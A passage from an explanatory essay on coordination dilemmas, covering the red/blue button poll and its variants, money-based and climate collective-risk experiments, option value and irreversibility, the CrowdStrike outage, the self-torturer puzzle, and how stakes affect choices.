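| Harris voters, yellow and purple buttons (205) | 70% | 18% | 12% |
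| Trump voters, yellow and purple buttons (189) | 64% | 29% | 6% |

Harris voters were 25 points more likely than Trump voters to choose blue, but only 6 points more likely to choose yellow. YouGov's margin of error is 3.9 points for the whole sample. For groups of about 200, the same method gives a margin of about 12 points for each gap and about 17 points for the difference between the gaps. That difference is 19 points, slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

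This is weak evidence, because YouGov broke the answers down in eight ways, and a few large differences are likely to appear by chance. Independents, for example, gave blue 66% and yellow only 52%. That 14-point difference is also just outside its margin of error, though independents have no obvious reason to prefer the Democrats' colour. Weighting adds more noise, because some respondents counted for more than six people. One Trump voter with that weight could move the group's result by about three points.

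Trump voters were also hardly more likely to choose red than purple. The share who weren't sure differed more, at 16% with party colours and 6% without. If the colours affected Trump voters at all, they seem to have made some hesitate to choose blue rather than attracted them to red.

### An 80% threshold

The blogger Aella ran a Twitter poll on a version in which blue needs 80% of the vote, and 66.5% chose blue. That is a larger share than in Urban's poll, but blue would have lost. If eight billion people had voted in the same proportions, the 5.3 billion who chose blue would have died.

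Raising the threshold can change whether blue or red is the better choice for a voter who counts all lives equally. Suppose the voter's belief about the blue share is a bell curve centred on 66.5%, with about a two-in-three chance that the true share is within five points of that. With a 50% threshold, pressing blue saves 0.017 lives on average at a 1-in-2,000 risk of dying, so blue is clearly better. With an 80% threshold, pressing blue saves 0.17 lives on average, but the voter is almost certain to die, so red is clearly better.

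Few people seem to have responded to the higher threshold. Aella and Urban have different followers, so we can't tell from the two polls whether it put some people off. But two-thirds of Aella's respondents still chose blue, which would have killed them because it fell short of the 80% needed. None of the polls in the first table reached 80% blue either. Perhaps people choose blue because it seems the decent thing, without estimating its chances of success. They may also have overlooked the threshold.

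### Buttons and blenders

A popular variant of the poll replaces the buttons with blenders. Everyone in the world is alone in a room with a blender large enough to climb into. If more than half climb in, the blenders don't start and everyone survives. Otherwise, everyone who climbed in dies.

Climbing into the blender is the same as pressing blue, and staying out is the same as pressing red. But many people who would readily press blue would never climb in, and it seems bizarre to blame anyone for staying out.

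The wording can also make red look worse. Suppose a kidnapper holds a secret ballot on whether to release everyone or kill some people. If most vote for release, he lets everyone go. Otherwise, he kills the people who voted for release. Voting for release has the same effect as pressing blue, and voting to kill has the same effect as staying out of the blender, though it feels very different.

Some variants change more than the wording. In an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel, a greengrocer puts a Communist slogan in his shop window to stay out of trouble. In a variant based on this story, the government punishes shopkeepers who refuse to display the slogan, unless at least half refuse. Displaying it is safe for the shopkeeper, like pressing red. But if everyone displays it, the government keeps its power over all of them, whereas nobody suffers if everyone presses red. Someone can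 therefore consistently press red and refuse to display the slogan.

The blender and the kidnapper's ballot are harder to explain away, because their payoffs are the same as the button poll's. Some defenders of red conclude that all three must have the same right answer. On this view, someone who presses blue but stays out of the blender has made a mistake in one of the two cases, and noticing the inconsistency lets them correct it. With lives at stake, these defenders argue, people shouldn't base their choice on words like "kill" or "blender".

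Their opponents reply that the best choice depends on what other people will do as well as the payoffs, and that the wording affects what people do. A voter who expects about 58% to press blue, give or take five points, has a 5% risk of dying if they press blue too. The same voter might expect only about 20% to climb into the blender, in which case climbing in would mean almost certain death with practically no chance of saving anyone. Someone who counts all lives equally should therefore press blue in the first case and stay out in the second.

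This reply is right, but it doesn't justify a change of answer by a voter who expects the same number of people to choose blue under both wordings. It also depends on some people responding to the wording itself, since otherwise there would be no change for others to predict. Some people surely do respond that way when the wording mentions a blender. A survey could measure how much of the effect comes from expectations by asking people to predict the result as well as choose.

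### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Both answers stand out, so people expect others to choose them, even though many other answers would work as well. Schelling called such an option a focal point. The language models that chose the number 1 when they had to match a partner's answer also chose a focal point.

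For voters who want everybody to live, the button poll is partly a problem of this kind. A unanimous vote for either colour would save everyone, and the wording can make one colour stand out. In Urban's question, the first consequence listed is that everyone survives if a majority chooses blue. In the blender version, not entering stands out because it means doing nothing and avoiding an obviously deadly machine.

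A focal point has to be much stronger to save everyone through red than through blue. If the wording leads 80% of people to press blue, everyone lives, but if it leads 80% to choose red by staying out of the blender, the other 1.6 billion people die. The blender wording makes red look like the sensible choice for everyone, but this is less reassuring the more people expect someone to climb in anyway.

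### The poll with real money

Everyone who answered these polls knew that nobody would die, so they could press blue to look kind or red to look clever. The polls can't show how many people would press blue if it might kill them, or whether respondents were trying to predict the result. They also missed most of the world's population, including toddlers, who Urban later said could vote.

Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025), in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, replaced the deaths with small losses of real money. They recruited 98 people online and put them in groups of seven. In each of ten rounds, each person chose a circle or a triangle without knowing what the others had chosen. One shape always paid £1. The other, risky shape paid £1 if at least four people chose it, and nothing otherwise. A second version paid 50p when the risky shape failed, and a third raised the full payment to £2. The table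 calls the risky shape "blue".

| Full payment | Payment if blue fails | People | Blue choices in first round | Blue choices in all rounds | Rounds with a blue majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £0 | 42 | 71% | 70% | 90% |
| £1 | 50p | 42 | 64% | 59% | 58% |
| £2 | £0 | 14 | 71% | 44% | 55% |

With the basic payments, the option equivalent to blue was chosen slightly more often than blue was in most of the polls, although the experiment had no colours, no deaths and no audience to impress. Random clicking can't explain this, because it would have produced an even split.

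Blue also kept its majority. Over ten rounds, the groups with the basic payments showed no sign of moving towards all-red. For selfish players, all-red is the only stable result under trembling-hand perfection, the stricter test of an equilibrium that allows for accidental presses. Across all three versions, 36% of participants chose blue every time and 18% never did. Konovalov and colleagues also mention a 2013 bank-run experiment by Olga Shurchkov, in which people cooperated more than theory predicts.

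These players didn't need to be very generous to choose blue. If each of the other six has a 70% chance of choosing blue, a player who chooses blue has a 7% chance of losing £1. There is also a 19% chance that exactly three others choose blue, in which case the player's choice saves each of them £1. On average, the player gives up 7p to save the others a total of 56p. Blue is therefore the better choice for anyone who values a stranger's pound at more than about 13p of their own money. This reasoning wouldn't explain pressing blue in a vote among billions of people who were each known to have a 70% chance of doing so, because it would be practically impossible for one press to decide the result.

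The other two versions are more puzzling. Paying 50p for failure halves what a blue player risks, but it also halves what a decisive choice saves the others. Doubling the full payment doubles both amounts. Neither change should affect the choice of someone who only adds up the money, counting other people's at a fixed discount.

Konovalov and colleagues suggest that people's concern for others grows more slowly than the sums involved, which would explain why blue did worse when the payment was £2. But only two groups played that version, and they initially favoured blue as much as the groups with the basic payments did. One group that lost confidence early could explain much of the drop. Their explanation for the 50p version contains an error, because the calculation leaves the player's own possible loss at £1. The drop in individual choices of blue in that version, from 70% to 59%, was small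 enough to be due to chance.

### The collective-risk game

Players who choose red in the shapes game are guaranteed the full payment. By contrast, nobody was safe if the group failed in an experiment that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2008. They called it the collective-risk social dilemma and meant it as a model of climate change.

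*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game in which six people each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, they can each put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If they raise €120 in total, they keep the money they have left, and the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If they fall short, they lose their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

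An equal share of the target is €20 each, or €2 per round. The table compares this with giving nothing.

| Chance of losing the remaining money if the group fails | Average kept if everyone gives €20 | Average kept if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

At 90%, players who care only about their average winnings have a strong reason to reach the target. At 50% they have no reason either way, and at 10% they have a good reason to let the group fail. Most groups failed at 50% and 10%. At 90%, only about half succeeded, even though players could see after each round what everyone had given.

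*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by only a small margin, which is the worst way to fail. At the 90% risk level, six players who raise €118 between them have about €20 each left and then probably lose it, so they keep an average of €2, half of what they would have kept by giving nothing. Similarly, deaths in the button poll are highest when blue falls just short.

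Groups in the shapes game did much better, with a blue majority in 90% of rounds at the basic payments. The most likely reason is that players who choose blue lose nothing if blue wins. In Milinski's game, contributors give up half their money even when the group succeeds, so players are tempted to free ride, like the townspeople who needed a dike.

Later experiments changed one feature of the game at a time. *Resource heterogeneity* repeated the 90% version and compared it with groups whose members started with between €20 and €60. The unequal starting sums led to an unfair division of the effort. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which players did better if they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Messages made no difference to committed free riders, but they made players who were already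 willing to contribute less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put language models into a collective-risk game with partners whose behaviour was fixed, so the best response can be calculated exactly. In Milinski's version, for example, five partners who always give €4 reach the target alone in six rounds, so a selfish sixth player should give nothing. If the five never give, the sixth can't reach the target alone and should also give nothing. If they each give €2 per round, they raise €100, and the sixth should supply the missing €20. As the paper's title indicates, the models cooperated but didn't adapt to their partners. The paper also notes that a model that splits the cost equally may be following a focal point rather than trying to be fair.

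Whether groups avoid a shared catastrophe depends most on whether they know where the danger begins. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports a 2012 experiment in which groups that knew the location of a dangerous threshold almost always avoided crossing it, even if they didn't know how bad crossing it would be. When the location was uncertain, cooperation collapsed.

In Milinski's game, if six players have together given exactly €120 and know that this is the target, each player's contribution is decisive. A player who held back a single euro would face a 90% risk of losing their remaining €20, so nobody wants to hold back.

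If the target could be anywhere from €90 to €150, with every amount equally likely, one more euro reduces the chance of failure by only 1 in 60. That is worth about 30 cents to the player who gives it and €1.80 to the whole group. Each player is therefore better off keeping the euro, even though the group is better off if everyone gives, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

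## Choices that cannot be undone

Players in Milinski's game could watch the fund grow, but they couldn't take back what they had put in. Voters in the button poll can't change their vote after seeing the result. In both cases, people would do better if they could switch options after seeing what others did. How much better depends on what they would lose by switching.

### Degrees of irreversibility

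A choice is irreversible if people can't restore the earlier situation, or if doing so would cost a lot compared with what is at stake. In a stricter but less useful sense, every choice is irreversible because time only runs one way. Sunstein (2008) makes this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* and complains that environmental policy relies on the idea of irreversibility without defining it well.

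*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) compares two mistakes by a manufacturer. A manufacturer who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month, but one who builds too large a factory can't easily turn it back into money. The second mistake is harder to undo, though it matters to hardly anyone except the factory's owner.

A good example is the choice between protecting the geysers in Yellowstone National Park for visitors and using their heat for power stations. If the government protects the geysers, a later government can repeal the law and build the power stations. But if power companies use the hot water first, the underground pressure will eventually fall and the geysers will stop, and no technology could bring them back.

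It is often less clear whether damage can be undone. A cleared tropical forest might look roughly like the original after a few generations, while damaged Arctic land could take centuries to recover. Even a forest that looks restored may lack some of its original animals. Fisher and Krutilla compare restored wilderness to a copy of a painting, which satisfies most museum visitors but not a collector. The same damage can therefore be reversible for someone who wants a pleasant place to camp and irreversible for a biologist who studies undisturbed forest.

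How permanent a harm is doesn't determine how bad it is.

| | People can put it right | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Slight harm** | A misspelt road sign | The loss of one holiday photograph |
| **Grave harm** | A badly broken leg that heals | The extinction of a species |

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes separate rules of precaution for irreversible harms and catastrophic harms. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. When a harm could be catastrophic, they should take special care to avoid the worst case. Deaths in the button poll are both permanent and grave, so readers can easily confuse the two properties.

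### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the value of keeping an alternative open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea to environmental economics. Henry considered a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The city could keep the forests and still build the road later if it found that people didn't value them much, but it couldn't get the forests back once it had built the road.

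Suppose a farmer can put a new treatment on a field. The treatment has a 95% chance of making the field worth $100 more and a 5% chance of ruining the soil for good, at a loss of $1,000. A laboratory test would show which would happen, but the test and the delay would cost $5.

| | Treatment is good (95%) | Treatment is bad (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treat the field now** | $100 | −$1,000 | $45 |
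| **Test first, and treat only if it is good** | $95 | −$5 | $90 |
| **Never treat the field** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Treating the field now is worth $45, which is better than never treating it, but testing first would be worth $95 if the test were free. The $50 difference is the 5% chance of disaster multiplied by the $1,000 the farmer would lose. The farmer should therefore wait for the test if waiting costs less than $50, and treat the field now if it costs more.

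In general, option value is the difference between two averages. For the first, the farmer learns the truth and then picks the better action. For the second, the farmer has to pick one action in advance. If *A* is the uncertain value of acting and *N* the value of not acting, this is

*E*[max(*A*, *N*)] − max(*E*[*A*], *E*[*N*])

where *E* means the average over what might turn out to be true. Here it is $95 − $45. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the difference is never negative. This makes sense because someone who learns more can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

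This result doesn't depend on the farmer disliking risk, since the calculation uses only averages. Henry proved that people who replace an uncertain result with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. A farmer who treats the field because treatment is worth $45 on average makes this mistake. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have made it too.

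Option value also depends on how irreversible the damage is. Suppose the farmer could fully repair the soil at some cost.

| Cost of repairing the soil | Average value of treating the field now | Most it is worth paying to find out first |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $95 | $0 |
| $100 | $90 | $5 |
| $500 | $70 | $25 |
| $1,000 or more | $45 | $50 |

If repairs cost $100, the $5 test is only just worth having. If they cost less, the farmer should treat the field without testing and repair any damage afterwards.

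### When waiting doesn't help

Waiting has option value only if the farmer learns something and can still act afterwards. A test's value is proportional to its chance of giving an answer. A test that gives an answer half the time is worth $25, and a $5 test is worth buying if that chance is at least 10%, so fairly poor information can still justify a short delay.

The usual argument for waiting before an irreversible choice can fail when people can learn only by making that choice. Charlier (1997) shows this in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A small trial would help if it stayed small, but the organisms can spread.

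Waiting can also be irreversible. A sick person who puts off treatment may become too ill for it to work, and a company that puts off an investment may lose the market to a rival. Mason and Weeds (2003) find that when the first to invest has an advantage, the risk that a rival will invest first reduces the value of waiting and can eliminate it.

Precautions can be hard to undo as well. A town might have a 5% chance of a flood that would do $1,000 of damage per household, and a wall that prevents it costs $30 per household. If the town builds the wall now and no flood comes, it has wasted the money. If it waits until it knows whether a flood is coming, it may not have time to build. Waiting is cheaper on average if the town has at least a 41% chance of still finishing the wall in time.

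Climate policy involves the same conflict on a much larger scale. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to emit less until people know how harmful they are. But equipment that cuts emissions may be useless for anything else, which is a reason to buy less of it until people know whether they need it. Kolstad (1996) analyses this conflict in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. The OECD makes a similar point about policy costs in general and gives the example of fishing boats, which are hard to convert to another use.

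Economists don't agree on which reason is stronger. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) used a model of economic growth and found no significant effect from the build-up of gases, but a small one from spending on controls that nobody could recover. One explanation for the first result is that a country that gets bad news can usually make up for past emissions by cutting future ones further. This fails only if the country would want to emit less than nothing. Saphores and Carr found no simple rule when uncertainty is small, but concluded that countries should cut emissions immediately when uncertainty is large enough.

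There is also a more technical dispute, because the 1974 results apply to yes-or-no choices, such as whether to build a road, while a country chooses how much to emit. Alistair and David Ulph argued in 1997 that the prospect of learning more doesn't necessarily justify lower emissions today. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* replies that the case for staying flexible holds more widely than most economists think, though it can fail, for instance when people are very unwilling to consume less in one period in exchange for more in another.

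Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, recommends paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while gathering information. This is good advice for the geysers, which will still be there next year if nobody touches them. It doesn't tell the town what to do, because the town can't keep the river as it is. The town may need to start building the wall to keep its options open.

### Letting someone else go first

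Now suppose there is no laboratory test and 1,000 farmers are considering the same treatment. Their soil is so similar that the treatment will either help all of them or ruin every field. If they all use it at once, each gains $45 on average, but there is a 5% chance that they lose $1 million in total.

If one farmer tries the treatment a season early, the others can see what happens. Waiting costs each of them $5. The first farmer still gets $45 on average, but the other 999 get an average of $90 each. If the treatment is bad, it ruins one field instead of 1,000, and the total loss is about $6,000, including the cost of waiting.

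One trial is so informative because the farmers share the same risk. All their fields could be ruined at once, but one farmer's trial can also protect everyone else. If each field had an independent 5% chance of ruin, a farmer would learn nothing from a neighbour's good harvest.

But each farmer would rather be one of the 999. Suppose they have only two seasons to use the treatment, and anyone who waits and learns nothing uses it in the second. That farmer gets $40 on average, which is $45 minus the cost of waiting.

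| | Someone else goes first | Nobody else goes first |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmer goes first** | $45 | $45 |
| **Farmer waits** | $90 | $40 |

If the farmers can agree on who goes first, that farmer has no reason to back out, because $45 is better than $40. If they can't talk to each other and all reason alike, each has to decide at random whether to go first. In equilibrium, going first and waiting must be equally good, which happens when the chance that somebody else goes first is 10%. Each farmer therefore has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of going first.

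About 90% of the time, then, nobody goes first and all 1,000 farmers use the treatment blindly the next season. The chance of losing every field falls only from 5% to 4.5%, and each farmer gets $45 on average, the same as if they had all acted at once. Being able to learn from each other doesn't raise their average payoff, because each farmer hoped someone else would go first.

The chance that at least one farmer goes first falls from 19% with two farmers to 10% with 1,000. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) finds something similar in a more general model. Once there are enough players, adding more only increases the number who delay.

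In their model, people learn from each other's decisions instead of from the results. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give the example of a recession in which some firms begin to see risky but profitable investments. A firm that sees one has some evidence that the economy is recovering. If many other firms invest, they must have seen opportunities too, so each firm has a reason to wait and see whether others invest. But if they all wait, none of them learns anything and the recession continues.

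When firms can respond to each other very quickly, investment may collapse because they take a slow start as bad news. This risk disappears as the time between decisions gets longer. But Chamley and Gale find that the result is still inefficient, because firms lose by waiting and learn too little from it.

If the farmers can organize, they can solve this easily by drawing lots and paying whoever goes first an extra $45, which would cost the others less than five cents each. Insuring that farmer against losing the field would be fairer still. Neither payment nor insurance helps much when the first person to try something could die, or when one trial could harm everybody.

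### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new things to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran critical services.

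The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the last one, it read a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had released four similar files in March and April without trouble. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that those files accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to look for it and the releases could not reveal the fault.

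Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but it didn't repair those that had already received it. Broken computers had to stay online long enough to download the corrected file, and many crashed again first. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to start these computers in a recovery mode and delete the bad file by hand. Customers with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key.

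Three days later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) wrote to the company about the disruption, which had reached emergency call centres. It cited reports that repairs could take days and millions of hours of labour. Meyers (2024) told the committee in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July and that about 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July. It thus took ten days to restore nearly all the computers after a mistake that lasted 78 minutes, and the time people had lost could not be recovered.

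CrowdStrike already had a safer way to release software. New versions of Falcon itself went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small files did not go through these steps because they had to keep up with new attacks.

Since the outage, the company has released these files in stages too. Each goes to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with a pause at each stage to look for problems. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The pauses have to be long enough for a fault to appear. This one would have appeared quickly, but a subtler one might take longer.

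CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes another change, which lets Falcon detect that a computer keeps crashing and switch it to a safe mode without human help. This makes the damage from a bad file much easier to undo, though it doesn't reduce the number of computers that receive one. The two changes work well together because a fault that is missed in the early stages may still be easy to repair.

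The drawback of staged release is that computers in the last group wait longer for protection against new attacks. Customers can now delay the files or lock their computers to a particular version. This is sensible for a hospital, but if every customer waited for the others to test each file, nobody would test it, like the farmers who all wait for a neighbour. CrowdStrike can avoid this by always sending files to some computers first.

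### A button poll with a running count

The button poll would be much safer if voters could see the count and change their vote until the poll closed. Here is what they would see at different points in a poll of 101 people.

| Blue votes on the screen | Deaths if the poll closed now | Changes that would prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None needed |
| 5 | 5 | 5 switch to red, or 46 switch to blue |
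| 30 | 30 | 30 switch to red, or 21 switch to blue |
| 50 | 50 | 50 switch to red, or 1 switches to blue |
| 51 or more | 0 | None needed |

As in the original poll, the totals at which nobody dies are also the equilibria for selfish voters. But voters can now make sure they reach one, because anyone on a losing blue side can see the count and switch to red in time.

Voters who want to save other people benefit even more. Suppose five toddlers have pressed blue and won't change their votes. In the original poll, the other 96 voters wouldn't know this and would risk their lives by pressing blue. With a running count, they can see that 46 more blue votes would save the toddlers. Anyone can press blue without risk, because they can switch back if too few others join. This works like the refund, except that voters have to switch back themselves before the poll closes.

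The danger is in the last few seconds. Suppose blue has exactly 51 votes. If one person then switches to red and nobody has time to respond, the other 50 die. Blue voters who see this coming might switch early to be safe, which would make the remaining blue voters more nervous. The result could be much like a bank run. A bigger majority would be less fragile. If blue had 80 votes, 30 people would have to switch before anyone died.

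A better solution is to extend the poll by an hour whenever someone changes their vote, so that nobody can switch at the last second. The poll could also end as soon as blue reaches a majority. People could change their votes until then, which helps while a majority is forming, but not afterwards, when everybody is safer if no vote can be taken back.

Neither rule always saves everyone. If blue never gets a majority, toddlers and people who have fallen asleep may still be on blue when the poll closes. But the other voters would have had a chance to rescue them without first guessing what billions of strangers would do.

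### One more step

One person can also get into trouble through a series of choices that each look harmless. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man attached to a machine that sends an electric current through his body. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a philosophy blog post, explains that the machine has settings from 0 to 1,000. The steps are so small that he can't tell neighbouring settings apart, but the highest settings are excruciating. Once a week he can try out the settings and compare them, and then he either stays where he is or moves up one step and receives $10,000.

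The puzzle comes from three assumptions:

1. At every setting, he would rather move up one step and take the $10,000 than stay where he is.
2. He would rather be at setting 0 with no money than at setting 1,000 with $10 million.
3. He can never move back down.

If he follows his preference each week, after about 19 years he will be rich, in agony and wishing he had never started. The third assumption makes this a disaster. If he could return the money and turn the machine off, he would suffer for a while and then go back to the beginning. He might start again, but he could stop whenever he wanted.

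Option value gives him no reason to stop, because he can already find out how every setting feels. His problem is that he knows what each choice leads to and still can't find a step he would refuse.

Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But if he chooses setting 250, he will still prefer setting 251 with another $10,000 when he gets there, and it is hard to see why a rational person should turn down something he prefers. White (2017) notes that philosophers who favour a plan disagree about what makes it reasonable and why the man shouldn't abandon it later, and thinks their answers are incomplete.

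Tenenbaum and Raffman offer a different explanation in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Many projects have no definite point at which they are complete. Someone writing a book can take any one afternoon off without ruining it, but will never finish if they take every afternoon off. Staying free of serious pain could be a project of this kind. No single step ruins it, so the man may take some steps, but he has to stop somewhere if he wants the project to succeed.

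This resembles the ancient sorites puzzle. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet after enough grains the heap is gone. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the reasoning, but few accept the conclusion that a heap remains however many grains are removed. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that if the self-torturer's problem is a sorites, it gives us no reason to change our theory of rational choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that it is one, but Elson thinks their argument fails, and White finds their account incomplete.

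It may be simpler to reject the first assumption. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain comes in degrees and isn't vague. Less pain is always better, so the man doesn't need to stay below some vague limit. At least some of the steps make him a little worse off, whether or not he notices, which is the same reply consequentialists made about Kagan's switches.

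Suppose he would pay $40 to avoid the pain of the first step, $80 to avoid the pain of the second, and so on. The table shows how he would do at different stopping points.

| Stops at setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $0.2 million | Gains $0.8 million |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.3 million | Gains $1.2 million |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | About even |
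| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | Loses $10 million |

With these numbers, he should stop at 250, because the pain added by each later step outweighs the $10,000 he gains. In practice, he would probably want to stop even earlier, since another $10,000 matters less to someone who already has $2 million.

He can't find this point by comparing each setting with the next, but he could use his weekly trials to compare settings 100 steps apart and ask whether the extra money would be worth the extra pain. Going from 250 to 350, for example, brings in another $1 million and causes another $1.2 million worth of pain, a difference he may well be able to feel.

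People who think that pain can't get worse without being noticed will reject this answer, as they rejected Parfit's simpler explanation of the Harmless Torturers, so they need another reason for the man to stop. Portmore argues in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that there could be one even if moving up always best satisfies the man's preferences, because what best satisfies them isn't always what he ought to do.

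The man would find it easiest to have someone lock the machine at 250 before he starts. He would give up the freedom to take another step, which he would want to do every week, but he would not have to keep refusing.

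## How stakes and reversibility change the difficulty of a choice

The stakes of a choice are how much better its best outcome is than its worst, and its difficulty is how hard it is to tell which option is best. An important choice can be easy and a trivial one hard, although people often call a choice hard when they mean that a lot depends on it. The self-torturer, for example, can't find a step he would refuse, even though no single step makes much difference to his life.

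| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | Leaving a burning room | Choosing between two cancer treatments with different side effects |
| **Low stakes** | Taking an umbrella out in the rain | Choosing a dish from a very good menu |

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Hard Choices, Fredkin's Paradox, and Is Ethics a Waste of Time* (2018) gives the example of a menu, where dishes can be hard to compare because each is appealing in its own way. Fredkin's paradox, named after the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, is that the closer two options seem in value, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. People may therefore agonize longest over decisions they could safely make by tossing a coin.

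When two options are about equally good, it matters less which one is chosen, but the stakes can still be high. If two treatments each give a patient a 70% chance of survival, the patient's life is at stake, but choosing one treatment over the other doesn't change the chance of survival. If one gives a 90% chance and the other 50%, the stakes are the same but the choice is easy.

### The button poll for a dollar

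Suppose people who press blue each lose a dollar, instead of dying, if blue fails to get a majority. For a selfish voter, red still weakly dominates blue. The equilibria are the same, and the losses are still greatest when blue falls just short of a majority.

The calculation for a single voter doesn't change either. A voter who thinks every blue share from 25% to 75% is equally likely can expect pressing blue to save other people one dollar on average and cost the voter 50 cents. Blue is better unless the voter values their own dollar more than twice as much as a stranger's, the same ratio as for lives.

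When the stake is a dollar instead of a life, the biggest change is that people can reverse the loss. If 49% press blue and lose, the red pressers can repay them in full by giving about 96 cents each, but nobody can bring back the dead. A dollar also matters much more to some people than to others, so a rich voter may well care more about a poor stranger's dollar than about their own.

Other voters may also behave differently when the stakes change. In the shapes game, where a failed blue choice cost players £1, about 70% of choices were blue. A voter might expect a similar share to press blue when they risk losing a dollar, but far fewer when they risk death. Blue could then be the better choice in the dollar version and red in the original, even for someone who gave the outcomes the same relative value in both.

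### Multiplying the stakes

In expected-utility theory, a utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the best option is the one with the highest average utility. If an option leads to outcomes with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its expected utility is

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number *k* multiplies this sum by *k*, so an option that had a higher expected utility than another still does. For example, a 50% chance of 12 units is better than a certain 5, because it is worth 6 on average. If all the utilities are a thousand times as large, the comparison is between 6,000 and 5,000. Choosing the worse option now loses 1,000 units on average instead of 1, but the better option is the same.

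This rule applies only if all the utilities grow in proportion. When a climber moves from a practice wall to a cliff, a fall becomes much worse, but reaching the top doesn't become correspondingly more rewarding. That can easily change whether the climb is worth attempting.

Even when all the utilities grow by the same factor, information becomes more valuable. The farmer with the risky soil treatment could gain $100 or lose $1,000, and a test was worth up to $50. On a garden plot where the farmer could gain $1 or lose $10, the test would be worth at most 50 cents. If the test costs $5 in both places, the farmer should test the field but treat the garden without testing. However high the stakes, though, information is worth nothing if it couldn't change the choice, so someone in a burning room has no reason to study the fire before leaving.

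Higher stakes can also matter because utility doesn't grow in proportion to money. Many people would rather have a 50% chance of $3 than a certain $1, but would take a certain $1 million over a 50% chance of $3 million. Both choices can maximize expected utility, because the second and third million would improve their lives less than the first. Valuing lives this way is more controversial, since the thousandth person to die in a disaster loses as much as the first.

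Giving extra weight to the worst outcome makes people more cautious, but it doesn't by itself make them more cautious as the stakes rise. Suppose someone scores a bet by taking the midpoint between its average result and its worst. An even chance of winning $2 or losing $1 averages 50 cents and has a worst result of −$1, so it scores −25 cents and they refuse it. If the amounts are a thousand times as large, the score is −$250 and they refuse it again. Maximin, which ranks choices only by their worst outcomes, also gives the same answer at every scale. Stakes do matter to someone who sets a fixed limit on losses, such as never risking their home.

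### Real and imaginary prizes

Economists often assume that the utility of a prize *x* is *x*^(1 − *r*), where *r* measures how strongly a person dislikes risk. When *r* is between 0 and 1, multiplying every prize by *k* multiplies every utility by *k*^(1 − *r*), so people should make the same choices at any scale. Holt and Laury tested this prediction in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) with 212 people, mostly students, at three American universities.

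Each person made ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was 10% in the first choice and rose to 100% in the last. Someone who wanted the most money on average would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch. The researchers then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. Most participants made the choices with these larger prizes hypothetically first, and then for cash.

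| Size of prizes | Average safe choices, imaginary prizes | Average safe choices, real prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.2 |
| 20 times as large | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times as large | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times as large | 5.3 | 7.2 |

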